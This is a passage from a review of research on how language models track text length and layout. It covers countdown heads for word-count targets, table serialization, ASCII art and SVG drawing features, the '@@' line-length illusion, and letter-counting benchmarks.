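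To use alignment fully, a model would have to detect that a value and a heading on an earlier line start the same number of characters into their lines, which requires character counts. The gain doesn't prove that models do this. The plain version can also list a table's cells in a confusing order and separate labels from their values, so some of the improvement may come from having related items next to each other.

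That kind of closeness matters a great deal. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) wrote out the same 256-cell tables either row by row, with the column names listed once at the top, or column by column, with each name beside its values. They asked three small models to look up values such as the salary of the employee called Bob. The models scored 42 to 54 points higher with the row-by-row version when the table had 64 rows and 4 columns, and 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column version when it had 4 rows and 64 columns.

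The wrong answers show that the model usually found the row but not the column. On the wide tables written by row, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose a value from the correct row 69 percent of the time but from the correct column only 4 percent of the time. Picking cells at random would give 25 and 1.6 percent. To find the column, the model has to work out that "Salary" is, say, the 37th name and then pick the 37th value in Bob's row. This means comparing two positions, as boundary heads do with character counts. So even when a probe can read the column index almost perfectly, like those of Bassi and Tomar, the model may not be able to use it. Their tables also had at most nine columns.

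Models can sometimes handle wide tables, however. In one test in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model had to find the column containing the answer among up to 60 others and copy from it, and it scored at or near the maximum for most widths. The prompt included completed rows in which the answer matched that column, so the model could learn where to look from these examples and didn't need to match a column name at the top with a position further down.

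Finding a table cell seems to depend mostly on the first half of a model's layers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* that attention spreads over the whole table in early layers and narrows to the relevant cells in the middle ones. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, Llama-3.1-8B focused on the "Gold" heading and the cell for China. Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers lowered the scores of five models by 44 to 65 points. Blocking it in the last quarter hurt the Qwen models a lot but the Llama models only a little. Because blocking attention removes the cells' contents as well as their positions, the experiment can't show which layers handle layout.

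Reordering a table's rows and columns without changing the contents of any cell isolates position better. *The Power of Order* (2026) searched for orderings that lead a model to a wrong answer. In the example it examines most closely, reordering cut the model's attention by a factor of more than four on the cell that identifies the correct row, and by a factor of more than three on the number the question asks for.

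## Counting down to a required length

Writing a ten-word sentence on request poses much the same problem as line breaking. The model has to track its position, compare it with a goal and work out how much is left. Dunefsky and colleagues found three attention heads that do this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also found signs that the same heads are active in many other kinds of text.

### A sentence that ends in a given word

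The researchers started with requests such as *Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope"*. The required last word makes the model's plan easy to detect, because "telescope" becomes likely as soon as the model is ready to end the sentence. For targets below 11 words, nearly all the model's sentences have exactly the right length. Errors grow slowly for longer targets, and the median error is still under four words at a target of 24.

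The researchers used activation patching to find where the model holds the required length. Suppose the model starts its six-word and ten-word sentences with the same five words. The researchers would stop the ten-word sentence after those five words and replace the vector at one token of the prompt with its counterpart from the six-word prompt. If "telescope" then became likely as the sixth word, the vector at that token must carry the length.

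They tried this at every layer, at the number and at the token after it, "-word". At "-word", the replacement started to work at about layer 4 and almost stopped after layer 18. The model therefore copies the length from the number to "-word" early on, and later tokens read it from there. Since the effect disappeared so abruptly, they probably do most of this reading in layer 18.

Next, Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each head in layer 18 copied from "-word" to each position in the sentence. Only three copied a noticeable amount. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 in the middle and head 30 right at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length, so the researchers call them *countdown heads*.

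The evidence for these three heads is weaker than the evidence for the layer. The researchers did not remove the heads to see whether sentences came out at the wrong length. They also plotted the heads' output against the fraction of the sentence completed, where a head that tracks that fraction looks the same as one that counts the words remaining.

### Goals that the prompt does not state

In wrapped text, the model has to infer the required length. To test whether the countdown heads also work when the length is inferred, the researchers wrote prompts with several random strings of letters and digits, all the same length and each enclosed in backticks. After two such strings, the model predicts that the third will be the same length.

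They then took a prompt with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the vectors at the closing backticks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. They ran each of the 45 combinations of lengths five times. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, and was nearly as accurate as when the prompt contained the shorter strings. So Llama stores the length of a finished string at the token that closes it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the length of a finished line at the newline.

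The model also seems to represent stated and inferred lengths in the same way. Its heads share *keys* (the vectors for earlier tokens that a head compares with the current token's query) in groups of eight, and the three countdown heads belong to the same group. The researchers compared the keys at "-word" with those at the ends of random strings and DNA sequences. Each length in one kind of prompt had a single best match in another, and the matching lengths had a nearly linear relationship ($r^2$ from 0.93 to 0.97).

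The slope of that line is a conversion rate. For example, if the key for ten words best matched the key for 40 characters, the rate would be four characters per word. The paper describes the countdown in tokens, which might be the common unit, but no experiment separates tokens from words or characters. Comparing strings with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens would be a good test. The evidence for a shared code is also only a correlation so far. A causal test would be to patch the key for a ten-word request into a closing backtick and see where the string ends.

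### Comparison with line breaking

The countdown heads compare position with required length much as Haiku's boundary heads compare position with line width. The keys for lengths from 5 to 49 characters lie on one curve, and the queries for positions in the string on another. In heads 24 and 30, the query for each position best matches the key for the same length, while in head 28 it best matches the key for a somewhat greater length. The similarities also show ringing, and the alignment comes from the heads' own weights, as in Haiku.

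| | Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Countdown in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Goal measured in | Characters | Words or characters |
| Source of the goal | Inferred from earlier lines | Stated or inferred |
| Goal stored at | Newlines | "-word" or a closing delimiter |
| Heads | About three to a set, in several layers | Three, in layer 18 |
| Result near the goal | A newline, if the next word doesn't fit | The required last word or a closing delimiter |

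The tasks also differ in how early the remaining length matters. In line breaking, it matters mainly near the limit, because a line can break after any word. A ten-word sentence has to be complete at its tenth word, so the model has to choose the earlier words to make that possible.

Nobody has tested whether Llama's countdown heads also place line breaks, and wrapped text is not among the examples in the paper.

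### Searching for other uses

Most studies of a model's internals choose a task and then look for the mechanism. Dunefsky and colleagues also worked in the other direction. From the sentence task, they built a probe for each distance from the end of the sentence, by averaging layer 18's attention output at that distance and subtracting the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) described the passages with the strongest responses, and the researchers picked out the ones they found interesting:

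| Text | What sets the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints of files) | The label "sha256", which implies 64 characters |
| Haikus | The pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| Cells in plain-text tables | The cell widths in the row above |
| A series of coin tosses | A number given earlier in the chatbot's own reply |
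| A rounded number | The number of digits requested |

The table cells are padded with spaces so that the columns line up, and the probe responds towards the end of each cell. This suggests one way a model could keep columns aligned when there are no bars to count.

A strong response does not prove that the model is counting down. Tweets often end in a link or a hashtag, so a probe could detect the end of one even if the model kept no count. The probes also read the attention output of all of layer 18, not just the three heads, and the paper does not report how many strong responses had nothing to do with length. Still, the DNA sequences found with this method gave the researchers the idea for the repeated-string experiments, which confirmed that the model uses inferred lengths.

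### Elapsed and remaining length in other models

To count down to a required length, a model has to track how much it has written as well as the target. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict how many tokens of a one-sentence summary a model had written. Predictions from the second layer's attention output usually had an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.99 in Llama, Phi and Qwen models. They were about as accurate when the prompt didn't mention length, so they probably reflect an ordinary record of token position rather than a plan for the summary.

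Changing this record can change the length. In one example, Llama-2-13B-Chat shortened a 22-word sentence to 7 words. When researchers multiplied the ten coordinates that best predicted position (out of 5,120) by −10, the summary grew to 19 words. Multiplying them by 10 cut it to 6 words, and doing the same to the ten least predictive coordinates had no effect. But the method failed in models whose attention heads share keys, such as Llama-3.1-70B, unless the researchers first trained them on the task.

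In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) probed for how many tokens remained in answers with no required length. On school maths problems, their linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Estimating the total length at the end of the prompt and then subtracting one for each token written gave an average error of 44, so the model's vectors gain information about the remaining length as it writes. Some of that information may be how close the solution is to its conclusion.

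In two artificial tasks, a probe estimated how much the model had left to write. When the model counted down from a given number to 0, the probe's error was only 4 tokens, because the latest number shows how much is left. The error was 34 tokens when the model counted up from 0 to a given number, because the remaining length then depends on both the latest number and the goal.

Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at layer 24, or subtracting it, changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. Merzouk and colleagues did not try random directions, and they note that the model may not normally use this estimate.

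### How exactly models write to length

Recent models often miss a short target by a word. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (June 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models got the length right 49.5 percent of the time, with an average error of 0.7 words. (The researchers excluded two Gemini models because their recorded answers were suspiciously short.) Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 82.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off scored 62.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the exact target only 58 percent of the time, but it always succeeded when allowed a range of 8 to 12 words.

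Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, almost never missed a target below 11 words, but it could write about anything as long as the sentence ended in the right word. The newer models had to answer a question, and the natural answer may have the wrong length. When asked for the capital of France in five words, GPT-4o mini sometimes answered with a six-word sentence.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. When Zhan and colleagues tested nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for a version with the number at the end of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 80.7 to 35.7 percent, while that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. In Llama, the countdown heads read the length from the token *after* the number, so a number with no unit after it might be harder for some models to use. Nobody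 has checked this inside the nine models.

Models do much better if they can reason in writing before they answer. COLLIE is a benchmark of writing under strict rules, such as a fixed number of words or a given word in a given place. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 50.9 percent when the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives 65.8 percent for GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, and 99.0 percent for GPT-5, which does. Even the smallest GPT-5 model reached 96.9 percent, so reasoning probably matters more here than size.

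In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at how one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used its reasoning to control length. It wrote a draft, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This works because the words in a draft differ, so the model can number them one by one. Reasoning doesn't help in the same way when the items are identical. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models how many copies of a symbol a prompt contained. Across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models, switching on reasoning didn't change the typical limit of accurate counting.

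Drafting a text and counting its words becomes impractical when the text is long, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed at 8,192 words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct missed targets from 16 to 8,192 words by 61 percent on average, so countdown heads do not make a model accurate at every length. Many of the 26 models Zhang and colleagues tested also misestimated the length of their own text. GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to report the requested word count even when its text was longer or shorter.

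Outside programs can do the counting instead. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes a counter that gives the model the current length of its text after each sentence, and Grand and colleagues describe programs that block any token that would push the text over the limit.

Newer models still differ widely in how well they keep to a long limit unaided. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write planning briefs, sets a limit of 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra stayed under the limit in all 50 of its briefs, while Claude Opus 5 reached or passed it in 27 of 30. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 7,100 words without the limit and 2,300 with it, so the limit clearly affected its writing. But its longest brief with the limit was 2,504 words, and leaving a margin of about 500 words requires only a rough idea of length.

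## Pictures made of text: ASCII art and SVG

A model only has to count in one direction to place a line break or end a sentence at a set length. To make a picture out of text, it also has to line up characters or shapes vertically. Language models write these pictures in two main formats. ASCII art arranges letters, punctuation and spaces into a drawing, and needs a font whose characters all have the same width. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is code that lists shapes for a browser or other program to draw.

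### Columns and coordinates

Here is a face in three lines of ASCII art:

```
 o   o
   ^
 \___/
```

| Part | Row | Column | Place in the sequence of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right eye | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Nose | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Left corner of the mouth | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Right corner of the mouth | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The corners of the mouth belong in the same columns as the eyes, with the nose halfway between. In the sequence, each corner comes twelve characters after the eye above it (counting newlines), but two invisible spaces after the nose would raise this to fourteen without changing the picture. To find the character above, a model therefore needs the column, which is the same character count as in line breaking, rather than a set distance to look back.

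Tokenization adds a further difficulty. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, points out that a vertical line of bars can be split into different tokens on each row, depending on the neighbouring characters. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a way to encode two-dimensional position by giving each token a row number (the number of newlines before it) and a column number (its offset in the current line). The column numbers would match the picture only if the offset counted characters instead of tokens.

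SVG code states positions as numbers. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, use a smiley face made of four shapes:

| Shape | Geometry |
|---|---|
| Face | Circle of radius 45 around (50, 50) |
| Eyes | Circles of radius 5 around (35, 40) and (65, 40) |
| Mouth | Curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), pulled towards (50, 80) |

The second coordinate increases downwards. The middle of the mouth is at $\frac{1}{4}\cdot 60+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 80+\frac{1}{4}\cdot 60=70$, ten units below its ends, so the face smiles. Changing the 80 to 60 would straighten the mouth, and changing it to 40 would make a frown. The model has to compare numbers to keep the eyes level, but it doesn't have to count characters. The order of the shapes affects the picture only where they overlap, because later shapes cover earlier ones.

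### Features for eyes, mouths and animals

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar at Anthropic looked for features that respond to parts of ASCII and SVG pictures. They had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and removed every comment that might identify the face or its parts. They then used sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to record which features were active. One feature was active on the eyes in both the ASCII and the SVG face, and also on prose about eyes in several languages.

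This feature depends on the surrounding figure. The eyes of the ASCII face are @ signs, but an @ alone does not activate the feature. It activates when the text includes the top of a head, made of an underscore, slashes for the forehead and the two @ signs. In SVG, a circle for the face has to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the feature stopped activating, as expected in a model that can attend only to earlier tokens.

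In SVG, that move can also change the picture, because a filled face covers any eyes drawn before it. A dog drawn by a person is a cleaner test. Its code listed the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose's code after the code for the eyes. If the nose and eyes don't overlap, this didn't change the picture, so the feature's activity depends on the order of the code as well as on the drawing.

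The dog drawings came from a second set of experiments, on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant). The base model had features for eyes, ears, noses, mouths and legs, and several were active on both a dog in SVG and the ASCII face. But when the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, rather than the mouth. They don't know whether the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes caused this.

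It is therefore unclear how much these features depend on layout. The eye feature in Haiku is sensitive to the number of characters in each ASCII line, which suggests some connection with the character count. But Tarng and colleagues did not investigate how any of the features become active. A useful test would be to move an SVG eye outside the face by changing its coordinates but not its place in the code.

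### Turning a smile into a frown

The researchers also used *steering* to test whether such features affect what the model draws. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal vectors, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They chose features that were active on ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for the smiley face, and asked for a similar picture.

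Without steering, the model copied the face with a slightly lower smile. Subtracting a "say smile" feature, which makes the word "smile" more likely, produced a frown. Subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. The same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. (The introduction mentions a change from frown to smile, but the experiment it then describes runs from smile to frown.) Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Willison's (2025) blog post about the study describes a figure in which other features turned the face into a unicorn, an owl and a lion.

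Steering a model along a direction connected with a word can change the shapes in a drawing, but this doesn't show that the model works out a new layout. It may have seen many frowning faces in SVG and could reproduce one from memory. The study also gives examples instead of success rates and doesn't compare the features with random directions. Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

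The study also doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, and Claude 3.5 Haiku probably trained on them too, so the shared features could have formed while the models were learning to connect pictures with words.

### What models learn from text alone

The earlier study *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested drawing and recognition without image input. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to draw shapes, objects and scenes by writing code in four programming languages. They could draw fairly complex scenes, such as a birthday party with a car-shaped cake, but with little texture or precise detail.

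They were much worse at recognising drawings. The researchers collected new sketches from people, recorded them as code, and asked the models to choose the right label from five. Guessing would score 20 percent. GPT-4 scored 23 percent on objects and 21 percent on scenes, and GPT-3.5 scored 23 and 38 percent. With 113 scenes, chance alone would typically move a score by about four points, so only GPT-3.5's result on scenes is clearly better than guessing. Because the sketches were new, the models could not have memorised them. The failures were mostly on unusual depictions, which suggests that the models knew a typical version of each object better than they could interpret an arbitrary arrangement of shapes. (GPT-4, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, is an uncertain example of a text-only model.)

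*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tested eight open models of 8 to 34 billion parameters, all trained only on text and code. The models wrote short programs that drew on a grid of 24 by 24 cells. When the prompt gave the exact position and size of every shape, 98 percent of attempts passed. When the prompt only named a subject and left the layout to the model, the models' average scores ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5. All the models could turn stated positions into code, but they differed widely in how well they could arrange a picture themselves.

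All eight models scored higher when they wrote SVG than when they used the researchers' own drawing commands, by 0.37 points on average, even after the researchers reduced the SVG pictures to the same coarse grid. Nedungadi and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen SVG in training. If so, part of their skill with SVG comes from familiarity with existing drawings.

Tarng and colleagues leave open whether a model plans a picture before drawing it. In two of the text-only models, Nedungadi and colleagues could read a rough layout from the internal vectors before any code appeared, but only the part that other models' drawings for the same prompt had in common ($R^2$ of 0.55 and 0.57). They could not read what was particular to the model's own drawing ($R^2$ of 0.005 at most). The models also reacted to shapes already in the code. When the researchers moved a shape to an area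 left empty in the original drawing, GLM-4 32B continued drawing 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when they left the shape in place. This looks more like composing step by step than following a finished plan.

In a larger study, *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of text prepare a model for learning to see. They trained language models from scratch on text, then connected each one to an image encoder and trained it on pictures. In one set of experiments, they trained 16 models with three billion parameters, each on a different kind of text. On tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best models had trained either on text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. Adding more reasoning text kept helping, while the benefit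 of adding visual description levelled off quickly.

Han and colleagues conclude that text prepares a model for visual reasoning and for perception in separable ways. Because they controlled the training data, this is good evidence that text matters. But every model had trained on images before the visual tests, so the scores measure how well text prepares a model for images, not whether it can interpret a picture made of characters.

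### Recognising ASCII art from public galleries

Benchmarks of ASCII art test this more directly. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 drawings by artists for *ASCIIEval* and asked models to choose what each one shows from four options. People scored 98 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. A later version of the paper added models from 2025.

| Model | Drawing given as text | Drawing given as an image |
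|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | No image input |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.3% | No image input |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% |

On ASCIIEval, DeepSeek-V3 did best among the models without image input, but scored only 11 points above chance. Scores can be much higher on a similar test, *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o scored 80.3 percent from text, GPT-5-mini 62.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.2. One possible reason is that ASCIIEval takes its wrong answers from the same group as the right one, so a model may have to tell one animal from another.

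Both benchmarks use art from public websites, so a model may have seen a drawing, or parts of it, in training. Jia and colleagues found that models reading text did best on small drawings, where a few neighbouring characters can reveal the subject. In larger drawings, these clues are farther apart and the vertical arrangement matters more. They also trained Qwen3-8B on written explanations of how to interpret such drawings, which raised its score from 28 to 36 percent. They attribute the gain to recombining memorised fragments, not to a better understanding of two-dimensional layout.

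### Working out a layout that is not in memory

A model cannot recall a whole drawing from memory if the drawing is newly generated. Chong rendered random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits as ASCII art, using more than 50 fonts, and asked six models to read them. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, read a single string correctly when given the art as text. Gemini's answers were the closest, averaging 39 percent similarity to the correct string.

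That is weaker evidence about text layout than it seems, because the models did almost as badly when they received the same strings as images (0.16 percent correct at best). The difficulty therefore isn't specific to text. Chong also told the models to give only the answer and did not measure how well people do the task.

Models have done better at drawing new layouts. *PlanarBench* (Nikitin and Kravchenko, 2026) gave models a list of connections between lettered points and asked for an ASCII diagram in which no lines cross. Models can't easily rely on memorised answers, because few such diagrams exist online and any letters can label the points. On 199 diagrams, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 159.5, Gemini 3 Pro 151 and Claude Opus 4.5 144, with half marks for partly correct drawings. Reasoning before answering raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 39.5 to 95.5.

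Across all 91 model configurations, the average score fell from 92 percent for one connection to 1 percent for twelve. Some decline is inevitable because each connection adds a chance of error, but if each one succeeded independently 92 percent of the time, all twelve would succeed 37 percent of the time. The much steeper fall suggests that fitting the connections together is itself difficult.

*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with drawing on randomly generated grids of up to eight objects. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5 percent when it described a grid and 53.6 percent when it drew one from a description. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse with familiar objects, which models could draw but barely recognise. Memory could explain the difference, because a model can draw a cat by recalling a typical example but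 has to work out the position of every object in a random grid.

Training can narrow the gap. After training on 4,000 examples of drawing from descriptions, Qwen3-30B improved its drawing score from 29 to 68 percent. Its accuracy on spatial questions, which it answered without drawing anything, also rose from 75 to 82 percent. Huang and colleagues also found gains on three other sets of spatial questions.

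The newest models can place far more characters correctly. In *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), models create pixel art on grids from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 cells, normally by writing a program and checking the result. In one variant, the model must write every row of pixels in a single response, without tools or a view of the picture. This is much like ASCII art, since each pixel's column depends on its place in the row. On grids up to 32 cells wide, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8 out of 100 this way and 81.4 with tools. On grids more than 64 cells wide, it scored 69.1 this way and 83.1 with tools. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged only 18.6 across all sizes and finished none of the 14 largest tasks.

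GPT-6 Astra can also use tools without seeing images, by reading the canvas as a grid of characters. Without images, its score for new pictures fell only from 82.3 to 80.5, but its score for editing existing ones fell from 88.0 to 77.8. To edit a picture, the model has to interpret a layout it didn't create. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge that scored these variants. Hong and colleagues had checked the judge against ten human raters on the main test but not on the variants.

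## Where layout tracking fails

Some failures follow from how attention heads measure line length. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that measure a finished line attend from the newline at its end to the newline before it, so the measurement should be wrong if they attend to something else. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on other kinds of text and found that they sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline.

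The string comes from Git, a program that records changes to files. In a diff, Git's list of changes, each changed passage starts with a header such as "@@ -14,30 +31,24". Git often copies a line of the file after the "@@" that closes the header. The copied line starts after that marker instead of after a newline, so in a diff it makes sense to count the line's length from "@@".

### A marker that diverts the counting heads

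The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line lengths. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline, which it had given a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

To test whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Half were a single character repeated, but the repetition made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, mostly code symbols or separators such as ">>" and "@@" itself.

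The strings that disrupted the newline prediction most also tended to divert the counting heads most. This is only a correlation. Code symbols also make a passage look less like wrapped prose, which could lower the probability of a newline even if the model measured every line correctly. A good test would be to leave "@@" in the prompt but hold the heads' attention weights at their original values. If the newline prediction recovered, the diverted attention would be the cause.

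A second experiment gives stronger evidence that Haiku's character count restarts at "@@". The researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, and inserting "@@" into one of them changed its answer, whichever order the options came in. The effect depended on how much text followed the marker. If a 40-character line had 15 characters after "@@" and the other line was 30 characters long, Haiku would tend to call the 40-character line shorter. If 35 characters followed the marker, it would correctly choose the other line. A general impression that the text looks like code wouldn't explain why the length after the marker matters.

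It is less obvious why a restarted count should *remove* a newline from the aluminum prompt. If "@@" makes a finished line seem shorter, the model should infer a narrower width and break the next line sooner. The inferred width may become so narrow that the current line is already far past it. Boundary heads respond when the count is close to the width, so they might not respond to a count of 42 and an inferred width of 25. A marker in the current line could also restart the character count and make the line seem shorter than it is. Gurnee and colleagues don't trace the steps between the diverted heads and the changed prediction.

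They call the effect a "visual illusion" and compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, though they say they aren't claiming a direct analogy. In both cases, a cue that is usually informative gives a wrong estimate in an unusual setting. Beyond that, the comparison is loose. People who look at the Müller-Lyer figure misjudge the length of the correct line, whereas Haiku seems to measure the wrong stretch of text. People also still see the illusion after measuring the lines, and it would be interesting to know whether telling Haiku to ignore "@@" corrects its answer.

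### Good line breaks and wrong numbers

A model can break lines well and still give the wrong answer when someone asks how long a line is. One reason is that a small error in its estimate of the character count makes a stated length wrong but often doesn't change where the line should break. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 characters. Rounding the estimate would give the exact count only 20 percent of the time. But in the aluminum prompt, a model using the same estimate would correctly judge 84 percent of the time that "aluminum." doesn't fit, and 98 percent of the time that "tin" does.

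Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested explicit counting in eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to give the length of 200 English words and of 200 random strings with the same range of lengths. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the prompt included four worked examples:

| Model | English words | Random strings |
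|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 94.5 | 100 |

The better mid-sized models of 2026 rarely get the length of a single word wrong. The benchmark doesn't include the largest models or any closed ones.

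The remaining errors depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Without worked examples or reasoning, the models gave the correct length for 97.7 percent of single-token words but only 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, they were correct for 100 percent of the single-token words and 75 percent of the words with six or more tokens. Many mistakes were off by one. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave 11 for the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into pieces of four, two and four letters.

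Larni and colleagues attribute the miscounts to tokens that contain several letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models counted the letters in single-token words almost perfectly. Adding up the pieces may be the harder step, although words with many tokens are also longer. Random strings don't fit that explanation well either, because they have more tokens than English words of the same length (about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2), yet all but the smallest model in the table did at least as well on them as on English words. Perhaps very short pieces are easier to spell out or add up than a few long ones.

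### Finding a letter

Position is harder than length. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning, so the scores are a historical baseline:

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
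| Give the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Give the position of its last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The first score probably overstates the models' ability. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right. Datta and colleagues removed this advantage by using equal numbers of questions with the answers 1, 2 and 3. The Gemma and Qwen models they tested still answered "1" most of the time, so they scored close to chance.

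On the position tasks, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer (an average correlation of −0.23 for first occurrences), while the number of tokens in the word made no difference. This is what one would expect if the model has to work out where a letter sits inside a token. Line breaking never requires that, because only the total number of characters in each token matters.

Giving a model spelling information helps with some of these tasks but not all. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that adding spelling to the token embeddings improved letter counting by 14.8 percent and tasks about a letter's position by 5.9 percent. Both the altered and ordinary models scored zero at writing words backwards, and typically wrote them forwards instead.

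Step-by-step reasoning can get around the tokenizer, because a model that writes a word out letter by letter gives each letter its own token. But reasoning did not help consistently in Larni and colleagues' tests. When Qwen3.6-27B had to say whether a string was a palindrome, reasoning raised its score from 91.9 to 95.5 percent without worked examples but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent with four. Most of the model's errors were real palindromes that it rejected. The tests with reasoning also used a different prompt format, so the reasoning may not have caused the drop.

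The worst results came from a task that requires counting many characters. The models received a document of 200 to 500 words and had to copy the text between two character positions. GPT-OSS-20B did best, with 6.75 percent of answers exactly right, and no other model exceeded 0.5 percent. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, many times the length of the longest lines in the line-breaking experiments. The count also continues across newlines instead of restarting at each one.

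The test's limit of 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together may explain part of the difficulty. A model that numbered every character would need several tokens for each one and could run out before it reached the right place. The score also gives no credit for an answer that is off by a single character. A small program could do the task perfectly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using one.

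### Whether the count is available for report

When a model gives a wrong count, it may not have computed the right one, or it may have computed it but not used it in the answer. Two studies support the second explanation.

Datta and colleagues traced how the models' preference for each answer changed from layer to layer. They report that the correct letter count gains support in the early and middle layers, but a few late components, mainly the last two MLP layers, then suppress it. The problem persisted in models with up to nine billion parameters. As discussed earlier, their probes may have partly relied on word length, so the early layers may not have contained a real letter count.

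Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a similar pattern when models had to say how many times a word occurs in a list. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding, but an MLP block 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Removing the block changed the wrong answer, which is good evidence that the block helps to cause it. The block had no such effect when the repeated items were digits, so the failure depends on the format. The probe result is less conclusive because, if a list contains only the repeated word, the count follows from the last token's position, and a probe could succeed by reading that position.

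Models may also compute the number only when asked, as Acharya and colleagues concluded for word length. The question adds more information in larger models, but only in the second half of the network, so larger models seem to be better at assembling the answer.

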